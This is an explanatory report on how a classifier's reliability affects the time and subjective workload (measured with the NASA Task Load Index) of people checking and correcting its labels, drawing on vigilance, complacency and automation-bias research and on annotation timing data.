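# Correcting AI labels: how a classifier's reliability and its explanations change the workload and speed of the people who check it

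## The task of checking labels, and how workload and time are measured

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories. For example, it might sort emails into spam and not spam, photographs by the animal in them, or insurance letters by the department that should answer. Classifiers make mistakes, and where those mistakes matter, organisations often have people check the labels and correct the wrong ones. How tiring and slow this work is should depend on how often the classifier is wrong. It may also depend on what else the screen shows, such as the estimated probability that a label is correct, or highlighting on the words that led to it. Both are explanation cues, which indicate why the classifier assigned a label or how likely the label is to be correct. Experiments on these questions come mostly from human factors, the study of people at work with equipment, and from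 human–computer interaction (HCI). Most use a questionnaire to measure how demanding the work felt and also record how long it took.

### One check, from start to finish

Suppose a company sorts customer messages into six topics. A classifier first labels each message with a topic. Annotators call this kind of label, assigned before any person sees the item, a pre-annotation. The checker then sees one message with the label "billing" above it and reads enough to decide whether the label fits. If it does, she presses a key to confirm it and the next message appears. If the customer is really complaining about a late parcel, she corrects the label by selecting "delivery" from a list and submitting the change. She can make a mistake either way, by replacing a label that was right or by leaving one that was wrong. Researchers call the second mistake over-reliance.

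Reliability is the share of the machine's labels that are right within a stated run of items. Because a single label is either right or wrong, experimenters group items into blocks to set a reliability, and hold the conditions constant within each block. A block of 40 messages at 90 per cent reliability has 36 right labels and 4 wrong ones; at 50 per cent it has 20 of each. The run needs to be stated because a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time over a week can easily be right only 60 per cent of the time during one afternoon.

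Software can record the time spent on every item without interrupting the checker, but to measure workload, someone has to stop and fill in a form. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports an online study with 20 complete responses, in which people took a median of 81 seconds to fill in the shortest version of the usual questionnaire. At that pace, a form after each of 40 messages would add 54 minutes to perhaps four minutes of checking. Practice would shorten this considerably, but hardly enough to make it practical. Experimenters also want to know how a reliability of, say, 50 per cent affects people, and that figure describes a set of messages rather than any single one. People therefore usually rate their workload once, at the end of each block. This produces much less data on workload than on time, since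 somebody who checks 160 items in four blocks supplies 160 times but only four ratings.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which came out of NASA's aviation research in the 1980s. It asks about subjective workload, meaning how demanding a task felt to the person who did it. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental and manual tasks to aircraft simulation, in which people rated ten factors that might be relevant to workload. An earlier version of the index had nine scales. According to the manual NASA issued with the computerised index, its researchers thought nine were too many for a simulator or a working cockpit, found fatigue irrelevant to workload, and found that stress and frustration overlapped. The final version has six scales.

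The index has since spread well beyond aviation. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) report that 522 papers at CHI, the main HCI conference, used it between 2006 and 2024, including nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers.

Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives ratings from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The table shows the scales with example answers, invented for this report, for one checker after a block.

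| Scale | What the person rates | 0 means | 100 means | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Low | High | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | Low | High | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Low | High | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | Own success, and satisfaction with it | Good | Poor | 30 | 2 | 60 |
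| Effort | How hard the person worked to perform at that level | Low | High | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, annoyed | Low | High | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | | | 240 | 15 | 730 |

The plain average of the six ratings, 240 divided by 6, is the Raw TLX. Here it comes to 40.

The original procedure also weights the six scales. They form 15 pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which here is 730 / 15, or 48.7. People give their weights once for each kind of task, not after every block, so a checker would normally use one set for all levels of reliability.

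The performance scale runs the other way from what many people expect. Its left end is "good" and its right end "poor", so that a high number always means more workload. Our checker's 30 therefore means that she thinks she did fairly well. If she had misread the scale and marked 70 to mean the same thing, her Raw TLX would have been 46.7 and her weighted score 54. An error of this size could hide a real difference between two blocks. The instructions in NASA's manual warn that the order had confused some people, and Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that it still contributes to confusion and wrong responses. Label checkers often get no feedback, so they rate their confidence in their own work, and a checker who approves wrong labels may think she is doing very well.

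### Weighted or raw

Most of the 8.7-point difference between the two scores comes from the physical demand scale, which hardly matters at a desk. Without it, the plain average of the other five ratings is already 46. Real data show much the same pattern. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analysed ratings of 716 simulator missions by 20 pilots, who set their weights by a method other than paired comparison. The raw average was 43.2 and the weighted average 47.0, with physical demand averaging about 14. An unweighted mean of the other five scales ranked the missions in nearly the same order as the full weighted index (rank correlation 0.97).

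Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted versions of the index. The raw score was more sensitive than the weighted score in some studies, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in others. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Most people use the raw version, which is quicker.

Another flaw in the paired comparisons is that they limit the weights a person can give. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Weight watchers* that anyone who compares the scales consistently gives the most important one a weight of 5 out of 15, or 0.33. Someone who feels that mental demand was nearly the whole of the workload has no way to express it. A consistent person can only produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order. The ties in our example mean that the checker made some circular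 choices, such as effort over time pressure, time pressure over performance, and performance over effort.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still defend the weights. Seven of their respondents did the full procedure after a chart-reading task, and their average workload score was 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without. The researchers take this as a sign that weighting adds a personal side of workload that the raw score loses. The weights do carry information, but we can't tell from the gap which score is more accurate, and seven people is a very small sample. The full procedure also took a median of 156 seconds, nearly twice as long as the short one, and median frustration with the form itself was 70 for the full procedure and 40 for the short one.

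The choice between raw and weighted scores makes little difference when comparing blocks within one experiment. If low reliability raised our checker's frustration by 20 points, her Raw TLX would rise by 3.3 and her weighted score by 2.7. The choice matters more when comparing scores from different experiments, because with these same six ratings the weighted score could be anywhere from 29.3 to 50.7, depending on the weights. Readers often cannot tell which version a paper used. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, examined 75 CHI papers and found 14 that named the raw version and two that named the weighted one. Fourteen papers had altered the scales, and half of those had changed them to seven points. Babaei and colleagues ask researchers to state the version, the scale format, the medium, any modification and why they are measuring workload.

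### Criticisms of the index

People rate their workload from memory, and it is not clear how they turn that memory into a rating. Babaei and colleagues use Xie and Salvendy's distinction between the load at a given instant, its peak, its average over the task, and its accumulated total, and note that a single rating may mix all four. The distinction matters in label checking because blocks usually have a fixed number of items, so a block with an unreliable classifier tends to take longer. If ratings follow the accumulated load, they will rise for that block even if no single minute was harder.

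Evidence is mixed on whether people's workload ratings reflect the average load of a task or give extra weight to its peak or ending. Yen, Wickens and Hart (1985), in *The Effect of Varying Task Difficulty on Subjective Workload*, varied the difficulty within blocks to see whether one segment would affect the final rating more than the others. The ratings matched the average load of the block, and its beginning and end had no extra influence. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Peak-End Effects in Air Traffic Controllers' Mental Workload Ratings*, had 20 controllers work through radar scenarios with a high or low peak and a hard or easy ending. Both the high peak and the hard ending raised ratings. Another 43 controllers, who only predicted how they would rate such scenarios, anticipated the effect of the peak but not that of the ending. Ballard and Stewart (2025), in *Comparing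 Post-Run and Retrospective Minute-by-Minute Workload Scores*, still treated it as an open question whether people report a peak or some kind of aggregate.

Defenders of ratings given after the task reply that people forget little. NASA's manual cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which these ratings correlated highly with ratings given during the task. But the people giving the later ratings had a visual replay, which checkers in most experiments do not. Delay by itself may be harmless. In *The Effect of Intervening Task Performance on Subjective Workload Ratings* (1984), an experiment with 30 people and a different rating method, neither a pause nor another set of memory tasks before the rating changed it significantly. The worry about peaks and endings seems real but manageable, as long as experimenters scatter the wrong labels at random so that one condition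 does not always end on a run of errors.

A second complaint is that the six scales overlap. Babaei and colleagues gave the index to 98 people after a typing task and calculated how well the other five scales predicted each one. The average variance inflation factor was 8.4, and they treat anything above 3.3 as redundant. Yet the scales' overall consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74) implies an average correlation between pairs of only about 0.3, so the overlap is probably limited to a few pairs. Mental demand and effort are the likely source, since they were the most redundant scales when the researchers added a second workload questionnaire to the analysis.

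Hart replies that the scales correlate because they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. That is a fair reply to the charge of redundancy, but it is harder to reconcile with the fighter-pilot data, in which Mansikka and Virtanen found two clusters, one of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and one of performance and effort. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, also doubted that the index measures a single quantity, and tried replacing the frustration and performance items with emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance. Hart considers it a strength that researchers can look at the scales one by one to find the source of a problem. For label checking, this is probably more useful than relying on the overall score, which would not distinguish frustration from mental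 demand if an unreliable machine annoyed people without making them think harder.

The objection that matters most for experiments on reliability is that people judge a task against whatever else they have done, so a rating of 60 out of 100 means little on its own. In the reading experiment in *Experienced effort depends on evaluation mode*, for instance, people's ratings of effort changed markedly depending on whether they judged displays of words jointly or separately. Hart accepts that such context effects occur, as they do with subjective ratings in general, and recommends giving people explicit experiences or instructions as anchors and taking care over what comes before each task.

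It is less clear whether one task affects how people rate the workload of the next. Hancock and colleagues found that ratings rose after an easier task and fell after a harder one. *In Search of Workload Context Effects Using a Compensatory Tracking Task* reports an attempt to replicate this, in which twelve people did a medium trial, then an easy, medium or hard one, then another medium trial. The difficulty of the middle trial made no difference to their ratings of the last. Babaei and colleagues had people do an easy or a hard memory task before typing, and the Raw TLX scores for typing were nearly the same, at 49.9 after the easy task and 50.6 after the hard one.

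This second result is weaker than it looks, because the same ratings also failed to show a difference that certainly existed. Half the participants used a typing interface that ran twice as fast as the other half's. The faster group needed about twice as many scanning steps per character, yet rated the workload at 48, against 52 for the slower group, and the difference was not significant. Ratings that don't reflect such a change may well miss carry-over too. But each participant had seen only one speed. With nothing to compare it to, they may have rated the workload as middling, which would show how relative the ratings are. Either way, the lesson for experimenters is to have the same people work at several levels of reliability, in varying order.

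In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) also question whether the index's ratings can meaningfully be added and averaged. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues cite work by Estes suggesting that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so that equal steps on the scale are unequal steps in workload. They advise using rank-based tests or models for ordered categories. The scale also has no known point at which workload becomes too high, but there are some scores to compare against. Hertzum's survey of 556 papers found an average score of 42, and people in two samples who did nothing but wait still scored 12 and 15.

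One can defend the index without claiming that it measures something real in the mind. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (De Winter, 2014) places constructs like workload towards the "operational" end of a scale, which means they should be judged by how well they predict. The index predicted speed poorly in the typing experiment, where its correlation with typing speed was only −0.23, but experimenters can time people directly. Timing doesn't show whether the work felt bad, and a crude rating is still useful for that when compared within the same person.

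### Time per decision

Studies of checking define time per decision in different ways. Some average the seconds over every item in a block, others only over the items that people corrected, and the two averages can differ widely even when they come from the same log. Timing may start when the item appears or when the label does, and may stop at the first click or when the checker submits. If the screen shows an explanation, the total usually includes the time spent reading it. A break can add minutes to a single item, which is a reason to report medians. However, only the mean can be multiplied by the number of items to give the hours a job will take.

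Time is also a poor measure of workload. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small tasks, such as simple sums or naming an Olympic medallist, to do alone or with a chatbot. Across all the tasks, the chatbot did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but rated effort fell from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point version of the NASA-TLX. On the easy tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with the chatbot. The researchers found out why by splitting the assisted time into writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it. The chatbot answered quickly enough, but people took an average of 48.7 seconds to write the prompt and 37.6 seconds to read the answer.

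Label checking splits most naturally by outcome. Let p be the reliability of the block, t(confirm) the mean time on items where the checker leaves the label, and t(correct) the mean time on items where she replaces it. If she catches every wrong label and leaves every right one alone, her mean time per decision is

T = p × t(confirm) + (1 − p) × t(correct)

If confirming a label takes 4 seconds and correcting one takes 12 (invented figures), the mean time per label is 4.8 seconds at 90 per cent reliability, 8 seconds at 50 per cent and 11.2 seconds at 10 per cent. In this example, a block with lower reliability is slower only because it contains more corrections. The checker still reads just as fast and trusts the classifier just as much.

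Suppose the experimenter measures a mean of 9.5 seconds at 50 per cent reliability, where the formula gave 8. The checker may have grown suspicious and started looking at everything for longer, so that confirming takes 5.5 seconds and correcting takes 13.5. Or she may still confirm in 4 seconds but take 15 to correct because she is tired of the menu. Both would give a mean of 9.5 seconds, so if a study reports only the mean, readers cannot tell which happened, or whether she simply made more corrections.

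With separate times for the two outcomes, the difference between a reliable block A and a less reliable block B comes apart:

T(B) − T(A) = [p(A) − p(B)] × [t(correct, A) − t(confirm, A)] + p(B) × [change in t(confirm)] + [1 − p(B)] × [change in t(correct)]

The first term is the time added by making more corrections at the old pace, and the other two are the time added by a change of pace. In the example of the suspicious checker, the first term is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 seconds, and the other two total 1.5 seconds, so the extra corrections account for about two thirds of the slowdown. This split works only for means, because medians do not add up in this way.

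### Telling more corrections from slower checks

A study needs at least a log of the time and outcome of every item. The most useful measure in it is how long people take to confirm correct labels. Confirming takes one keystroke in every block, so if it takes longer when reliability is low, people are checking more carefully (or tiring, which is why the order of blocks has to vary between people). It also helps to record when the checker opens the list of labels, as well as when she submits, because this divides correction time into noticing the error and fixing it. An experimenter can also remove most of the fixing time by using only two possible labels, each with its own key. Correcting then takes no more keystrokes than confirming, so a slower block suggests slower decisions.

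The log must also record accuracy, because checkers miss errors. Suppose the checker at 50 per cent reliability lets through 40 per cent of the wrong labels. She then confirms 70 per cent of the items, though only 50 per cent are labelled correctly, and with the original times of 4 and 12 seconds her mean falls from 8 seconds to 6.4. She looks efficient, but a fifth of the labels she hands over are wrong. When checkers make mistakes, the p in the formula has to be the share of items they confirm, which may differ considerably from the machine's reliability. It is better still to record separate times for four cases: right labels confirmed, wrong labels confirmed, right labels changed and wrong labels changed.

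The single workload rating at the end of a block cannot be divided this way. A higher score in an unreliable block might reflect the work of fixing labels or the strain of distrusting them, and the six scales provide weak evidence at best about which. Researchers can separate the two only through the study's design, for example by making corrections easy in one condition and laborious in another while keeping reliability the same.

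Item difficulty confounds logged correction times, and the log cannot remove its effect. Real classifiers tend to go wrong on items that are blurred, ambiguous or odd, which also slow people down, so a long correction time may reflect the item more than the act of correcting it. Partly for this reason, most experiments simulate the classifier. Researchers take items whose right labels they know, replace a chosen share of those labels, say 30 per cent, with wrong ones, and present the whole set as a classifier's output. This gives them exactly the reliability they want. It also lets them hold difficulty constant by showing the same photograph with a right label to one person and a wrong label to another.

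A 2012 experiment with a simulated classifier that was right 70 per cent of the time is still evidence about how people work with a classifier that reliable, even though classifiers have since improved. For many tasks, the experimental condition closest to today's classifiers will be the most reliable one, which also provides the least data on errors. A 40-item block at 95 per cent reliability contains only two wrong labels, hardly enough to estimate the time to correct one, and people find it hard to stay alert for errors that rare. Older results are also less applicable now because people came to experiments in 2012 with different expectations about AI from those they had in 2026, and because classifiers' errors may have become harder to spot. A good classifier makes plausible errors, which may be harder to notice than those a researcher scatters at random, so the times and miss rates from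 simulated classifiers are probably optimistic.

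## Monitoring a system that seldom fails

Most expectations about people who check classifiers come from older research on pilots, radar operators and factory inspectors, who had to notice rare problems when nearly everything they watched was normal. Someone checking a very reliable classifier is in a similar position, because they may confirm dozens of labels before reaching a wrong one.

### Watching gauges in a flight simulation

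Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported a much-cited experiment on this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). The details are in an earlier account, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Twenty-four people each completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, while a computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

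A pointer drifted away from the middle of its gauge 16 times in each ten-minute block. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. For some participants the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, a reliability of 87.5 per cent. For others it caught 9, or about 56 per cent. For the rest it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers asked everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they would have to deal with any fault it missed.

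The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block on, people with alternating reliability caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80 per cent. The detection rate stayed low among people with constant reliability. The researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group then improved but still caught a smaller share of the faults than the alternating group.

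Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency, a term NASA's aviation incident reports already used for "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". To explain it, they draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of something when they first meet it, and stop questioning that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. A computer whose reliability changed every ten minutes gave people no chance to form a fixed view. The results also count against some other explanations. People in the alternating groups did not neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the gauges, they reacted no more slowly, and all the groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without help.

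The two constant groups did not differ significantly. People missed about as much with a computer that caught 56 per cent of faults as with one that caught 87.5 per cent. This is weak evidence that the level of reliability doesn't matter. If the groups were of equal size, only six people worked at each constant level, and those at the higher level had just two faults per block to find. The two levels were also closer than they look, because reliability here meant the share of faults the computer caught, whereas for a classifier it means the share of labels that are right. The green light was wrong for at most 70 seconds of each ten minutes at the lower level and 20 seconds at the higher. The display was therefore right at least 88 per cent of the time at the lower level and 97 per cent at the higher, and someone glancing at it now and then would rarely have seen a problem at either.

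### When people stop looking

In the 1993 paper's second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected faults very efficiently however reliable the computer was. This kind of complacency therefore seems to require something else competing for attention, which most label checkers do not have, at least while they are checking.

What looks like complacency may also be a sensible trade-off. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, had people search images for threats with the help of an imperfect alarm while they did a tracking task like the one with the joystick. The participants changed how often they checked the alarm as they gained experience with it, and accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so that they could give more attention to tracking. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed threat would do.

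People sometimes depend less on automation as time passes, as *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) found in a surveillance task with several drones. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

The review links complacency to automation bias, in which people miss things because an aid did not point them out, or do the wrong thing because they followed its advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues similarly distinguished missing advice from incorrect advice, and studied how people responded when either followed a run of correct advice. The gauges were mainly a case of missing advice. A wrong label is incorrect advice, because it gives the checker a specific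 answer she might not have thought of herself. Even an alert checker can accept that answer, so the good results from the gauges-only experiment are only partly reassuring.

### Why watching is tiring

Vigilance means staying attentive over time in order to notice rare events. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter from the early 1990s, describes how Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a simulated radar display. Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found a similar decline, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. The problem still matters for people who work with automation. *Vigilance decrements in air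 traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review from 2026, lists controllers' lapses of attention, including slower responses when automation handles routine tasks.

Joel Warm, William Dember and Peter Hancock argued in 1996 that watching for rare signals is hard work, though psychologists had long thought it boring but easy. Much of the evidence came from the NASA-TLX. In the studies collected in the National Academies chapter, people who had done such tasks gave overall workload scores towards the top of the scale, generally higher than people gave for mental arithmetic or searching their memory. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to these scores.

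Watching takes mental effort even when nothing happens. Any item might be the rare one, so the watcher has to compare each with a standard, often one held in memory. Boredom alone doesn't seem to explain the high workload ratings, since they rose when signals were fainter, and the pace of the items affected them too. Frustration seems to build up with time. In *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004), people spent 40 minutes watching or listening for changes in a signal's duration, and their frustration ratings rose steadily. Improving people's performance doesn't necessarily make the task feel easier. Warm and colleagues found that whiffs of peppermint improved detection but did not reduce rated workload.

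One of these experiments, reported in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), is quite close to label checking. In it, 64 students played the role of inspectors in an electronics factory. A picture of a part flashed up every three seconds for 50 minutes, and 5 per cent of the parts were damaged, with one of two small dots slightly too far from the centre. Each student therefore saw 1,000 parts with 50 faults, about as many as a checker would find in 1,000 labels from a classifier with 95 per cent reliability. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part, while the others pressed it only for good parts, which is much like confirming label after label.

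The second version came from researchers who thought people miss rare events because repetition makes them mindless. Grier and colleagues reasoned that, if this were true, people who pressed a key 19 times out of 20 should find the work less demanding than the other group did. The two groups' workload scores were almost identical, at the upper end of the scale. Detection declined over time in both groups, though less steeply among those who pressed more often. That group also wrongly rejected 15.8 per cent of good parts, against 3.0 per cent in the other group.

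The researchers took the workload ratings as a sign of effort rather than mindlessness. But the students also reported more distress and worry, and less engagement with the task, than others did after sorting cards, and a bored person would also report low engagement. The NASA-TLX alone can't distinguish effort from mindlessness. Finomore and colleagues (2013), in *Viewing the workload of vigilance through the lenses of the NASA-TLX*, point out that the index does not specify which mental resources a task uses. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* still lists both exhaustion of mental resources and a wandering mind as explanations.

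Watching for rare events is moderately demanding by general standards, which is still surprising for work in which people hardly do anything. Grier and colleagues compared their 50-minute task with four minutes of card sorting, so some of the difference in workload may come from length alone. A 2015 meta-analysis by Grier, which *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites, covered 174 monitoring-type tasks and found an average score of 52, with the middle half between 40 and 63. Driving a car averaged about 42, the same as the overall average in Hertzum's survey. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of 19 articles, found that flight simulations of the sort Parasuraman used had average scores of 25 for easy versions and 63 for hard ones.

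### Why rare errors are easier to miss

When signals are rare, people detect a smaller share of them and respond more slowly to those they do detect. Fatigue only partly explains this. Signal detection theory, a standard account of such judgements, distinguishes a person's ability to recognise signals from the amount of evidence she wants before reporting one. According to the National Academies chapter, many experiments found that watchers' perception did not decline over time, but they became more cautious about reporting signals, perhaps because they had learned how few to expect.

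Reluctance to change a label can be rational when the classifier is usually right. Suppose a checker spots something odd in a message, and such hints are four times as likely to appear when the label is wrong as when it is right. In a block where 50 per cent of the labels are right, the hint makes this label 80 per cent likely to be wrong, and she should probably change it. In a block where 95 per cent are right, the same hint makes it only 17 per cent likely to be wrong. If she can't look further, she is more likely to be right if she leaves the label alone, though she will miss some errors that she would have caught in the less reliable block. But if she noticed the hint at a quick glance and the whole message is on the screen, she can read on to settle the doubt. Whether she does depends partly on the time and effort it takes.

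People's expectations of how often signals occur can also persist after the rate changes. Those who practised with frequent signals later detected more than those who practised with rare ones, even when both groups worked at the same signal rate. How often a checker meets errors early on may therefore still affect how many she catches after the classifier's reliability changes.

### The 70 per cent figure

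If an aid is wrong often enough, people might do better without it. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for the point where this happens, using 35 data points from 20 studies. The diagnostic aids judged the state of something, such as whether a fault was present. Wickens and Dixon compared people's performance with and without the aid, and related the difference to the aid's reliability. People did worse with the aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 per cent.

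Giving the crossing point as a single number makes it look much more certain than it is. If each extra 10 points of reliability bring 5 points of benefit, a fitted line that is 5 points too high or too low moves the crossing by 10 points, from 70 to 60 or 80 per cent. The studies also involved different tasks, and several data points could come from the same study. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of alerts from the same year, puts the threshold at around 75 per cent. It seems safest to read the figure as a broad zone in which aids stop being useful.

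An aid below the 70 per cent threshold can do harm because, according to the alert study, people may keep depending on it even when they would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability made more difference when people had a lot to do, which suggests that busy people rely on an aid because they have little attention left for checking it. The threshold therefore depends on how people behave when they are busy as well as on the quality of the aid.

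Later work shows people making the opposite mistake with good aids, trusting them too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people decided whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93 per cent of the time if signals and non-signals are equally common and there is no bias either way. Yet people with the aid did only about as well as the least efficient models of combining two opinions predicted, and they combined the aid's judgement with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. So people may not get most of the benefit an aid could give, even when its reliability is above 70 per cent.

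The 70 per cent figure also fits labels less well than alarms. An alarm has two states, so if faults and non-faults are equally common, one that is right half the time is no better than chance. A label that picks one of six topics and is right half the time is far better than chance, and can save the checker a good deal of searching. But the checker has to undo a wrong label, which takes time that ignoring an alarm does not. There is little reason to expect these differences to cancel out at exactly 70 per cent, and an experiment with text labels that were 10, 50 or 90 per cent right offers a more direct test.

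### Two predictions for label checking

The first prediction is that checking gets slower and more demanding as reliability falls, because checkers become more suspicious and have more corrections to make. Schuler found support for the role of suspicion in a meta-analysis of alarm studies. With less reliable aids, people more often checked the recommendation against other information and less often followed it blindly. In label checking, the other information is usually the item itself, so suspicious checkers would read the whole message instead of skimming it.

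The second prediction is about classifiers that are nearly always right. The checker then has hardly anything to correct, but she still has to look for errors. Her workload may therefore stop falling as reliability rises, or even go up again over a long session. The mental demand and frustration scales are the most likely to show this. She should also miss a larger share of the wrong labels. The two predictions are compatible, and together they imply that workload could be lowest somewhere below perfect reliability. An experiment that tests reliability only up to 90 per cent might not reach that point.

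Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that as AI becomes more accurate, people spend less effort judging its output, largely because they skip some of the checking, and so they miss a disproportionate number of the rare errors. The paper is theoretical and relies on earlier research for this claim. It also gives a simple formula for the number of errors that get through, which multiplies the number of items by the share that are wrong and by the share of those errors that the reviewer misses.

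Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 labels from a classifier that is 90 per cent reliable. If she catches 80 of the 100 wrong labels, 20 get through. At 98 per cent reliability only 20 labels are wrong, so the result is no worse even if she catches none of them. Lower vigilance does real damage when something else also changes, such as her workload. If her employer responds to the better classifier by giving her 3,000 labels, 60 are wrong, and if she catches 40 per cent of those, 36 get through. Naito expects workloads to grow in this way wherever anyone can submit AI-written material for review, as with patent applications and scientific papers. Rare errors can also be the more serious ones, which a count of errors does not show.

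How well these predictions hold depends on how much judging labels resembles watching gauges. Parasuraman's participants could go for minutes without looking at the gauges, while a checker has to press a key for every item, so she at least sees each one. Results from Grier's second group suggest that this may slow the decline in detection, but detection still declined, and a checker can press the key without reading the message. The label also stays on the screen until she has dealt with it. In the earlier experiments, a drifting pointer was gone after ten seconds and a damaged part after a fifth of a second, so participants missed some signals because they looked too late. A checker who sets her own pace can pause or reread a sentence when her mind wanders. Some of the effect that older experiments found in missed signals could therefore appear as longer times on a few items.

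## Correcting a machine's labels compared with labelling by hand

Checking a machine's labels saves work only if it takes less time than labelling everything by hand. The most detailed figures on this come from a platform that processes hundreds of millions of documents a year, such as court judgments, invoices and tax certificates. Its staff copy facts such as the date of a ruling or the amount due into database fields. For some fields, a vision-language model (VLM), which reads page images, suggests a value, and an annotator checks it much as she would check a label.

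### Three months of document records

In *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs*, Evdokimov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) analysed several million field entries made by 50 trained annotators over three months. The software had logged how long each entry took and whether the annotator typed the value by hand, confirmed the suggested value or replaced it. The researchers measured manual time only on fields where the machine offered no suggestion. They divided the median times for confirming and for correcting by the median manual time.

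Confirming a value took 0.30 times as long as entering one by hand, with estimates for individual annotators ranging from 0.27 to 0.34. Correcting a value took 1.08 times as long as entering one by hand, and every annotator was slower at it, with estimates ranging from 1.04 to 1.17.

Correcting a wrong value takes longer than filling an empty field. The annotator first has to read the suggestion, compare it with the document and notice that the two differ. Evdokimov and colleagues attribute the extra time to detecting the error and to the mental switch of discarding a value that is already on the screen. If checking did nothing to speed up the entry that follows, a correction would take about 1.3 times the manual time, 0.3 for checking and 1 for finding and typing the value. The actual figure is 1.08, probably because an annotator who has just checked a value already knows where on the page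 to look.

### The average time and the break-even point

With these two figures, the formula for mean time per decision gives the time that checking takes at any reliability, as a share of the manual time. The table uses the rounded figure of 1.1 and assumes that the checker catches every error.

| Reliability | Time spent confirming | Time spent correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
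| 90% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Even suggestions that are wrong half the time save 30 per cent of the work. Improving an already reliable model saves little more. At 90 per cent reliability, annotators already spend over two thirds of their time confirming suggestions, and a perfect model would only cut the total from 0.38 to 0.30 of the work of labelling by hand. Saving more means leaving some fields unchecked, which the platform's rules allow for any field on which the model is at least 95 per cent accurate.

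The break-even reliability, above which correcting is faster than working by hand, is 12.5 per cent. Wickens and Dixon found a much higher threshold for diagnostic aids, about 70 per cent, but they measured how well people performed, whereas the document figures cover only time. The formula leaves out the harm done by wrong values that checkers miss, so a suggestion could save time and still make the finished records worse.

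The 12.5 per cent figure is also quite sensitive to the inputs. With the measured 1.08 instead of the rounded 1.1, break-even falls to about 10 per cent. Across estimates from individual annotators, it ranges from about 5 to about 20 per cent. The formula treats ratios of medians as ratios of means, which could matter if a few corrections take very long.

The biggest doubt is about the manual time, because it was measured on fields without suggestions. A company may well lack a model for the hardest-to-read fields, which would also take longer by hand. If the fields with suggestions would really take only 80 per cent of the measured manual time, confirming would take 0.375 times the true manual time and correcting 1.35 times, which would move break-even to 36 per cent. If the fields without suggestions are the easier ones, the bias is in the opposite direction, and correcting might be no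 slower than typing.

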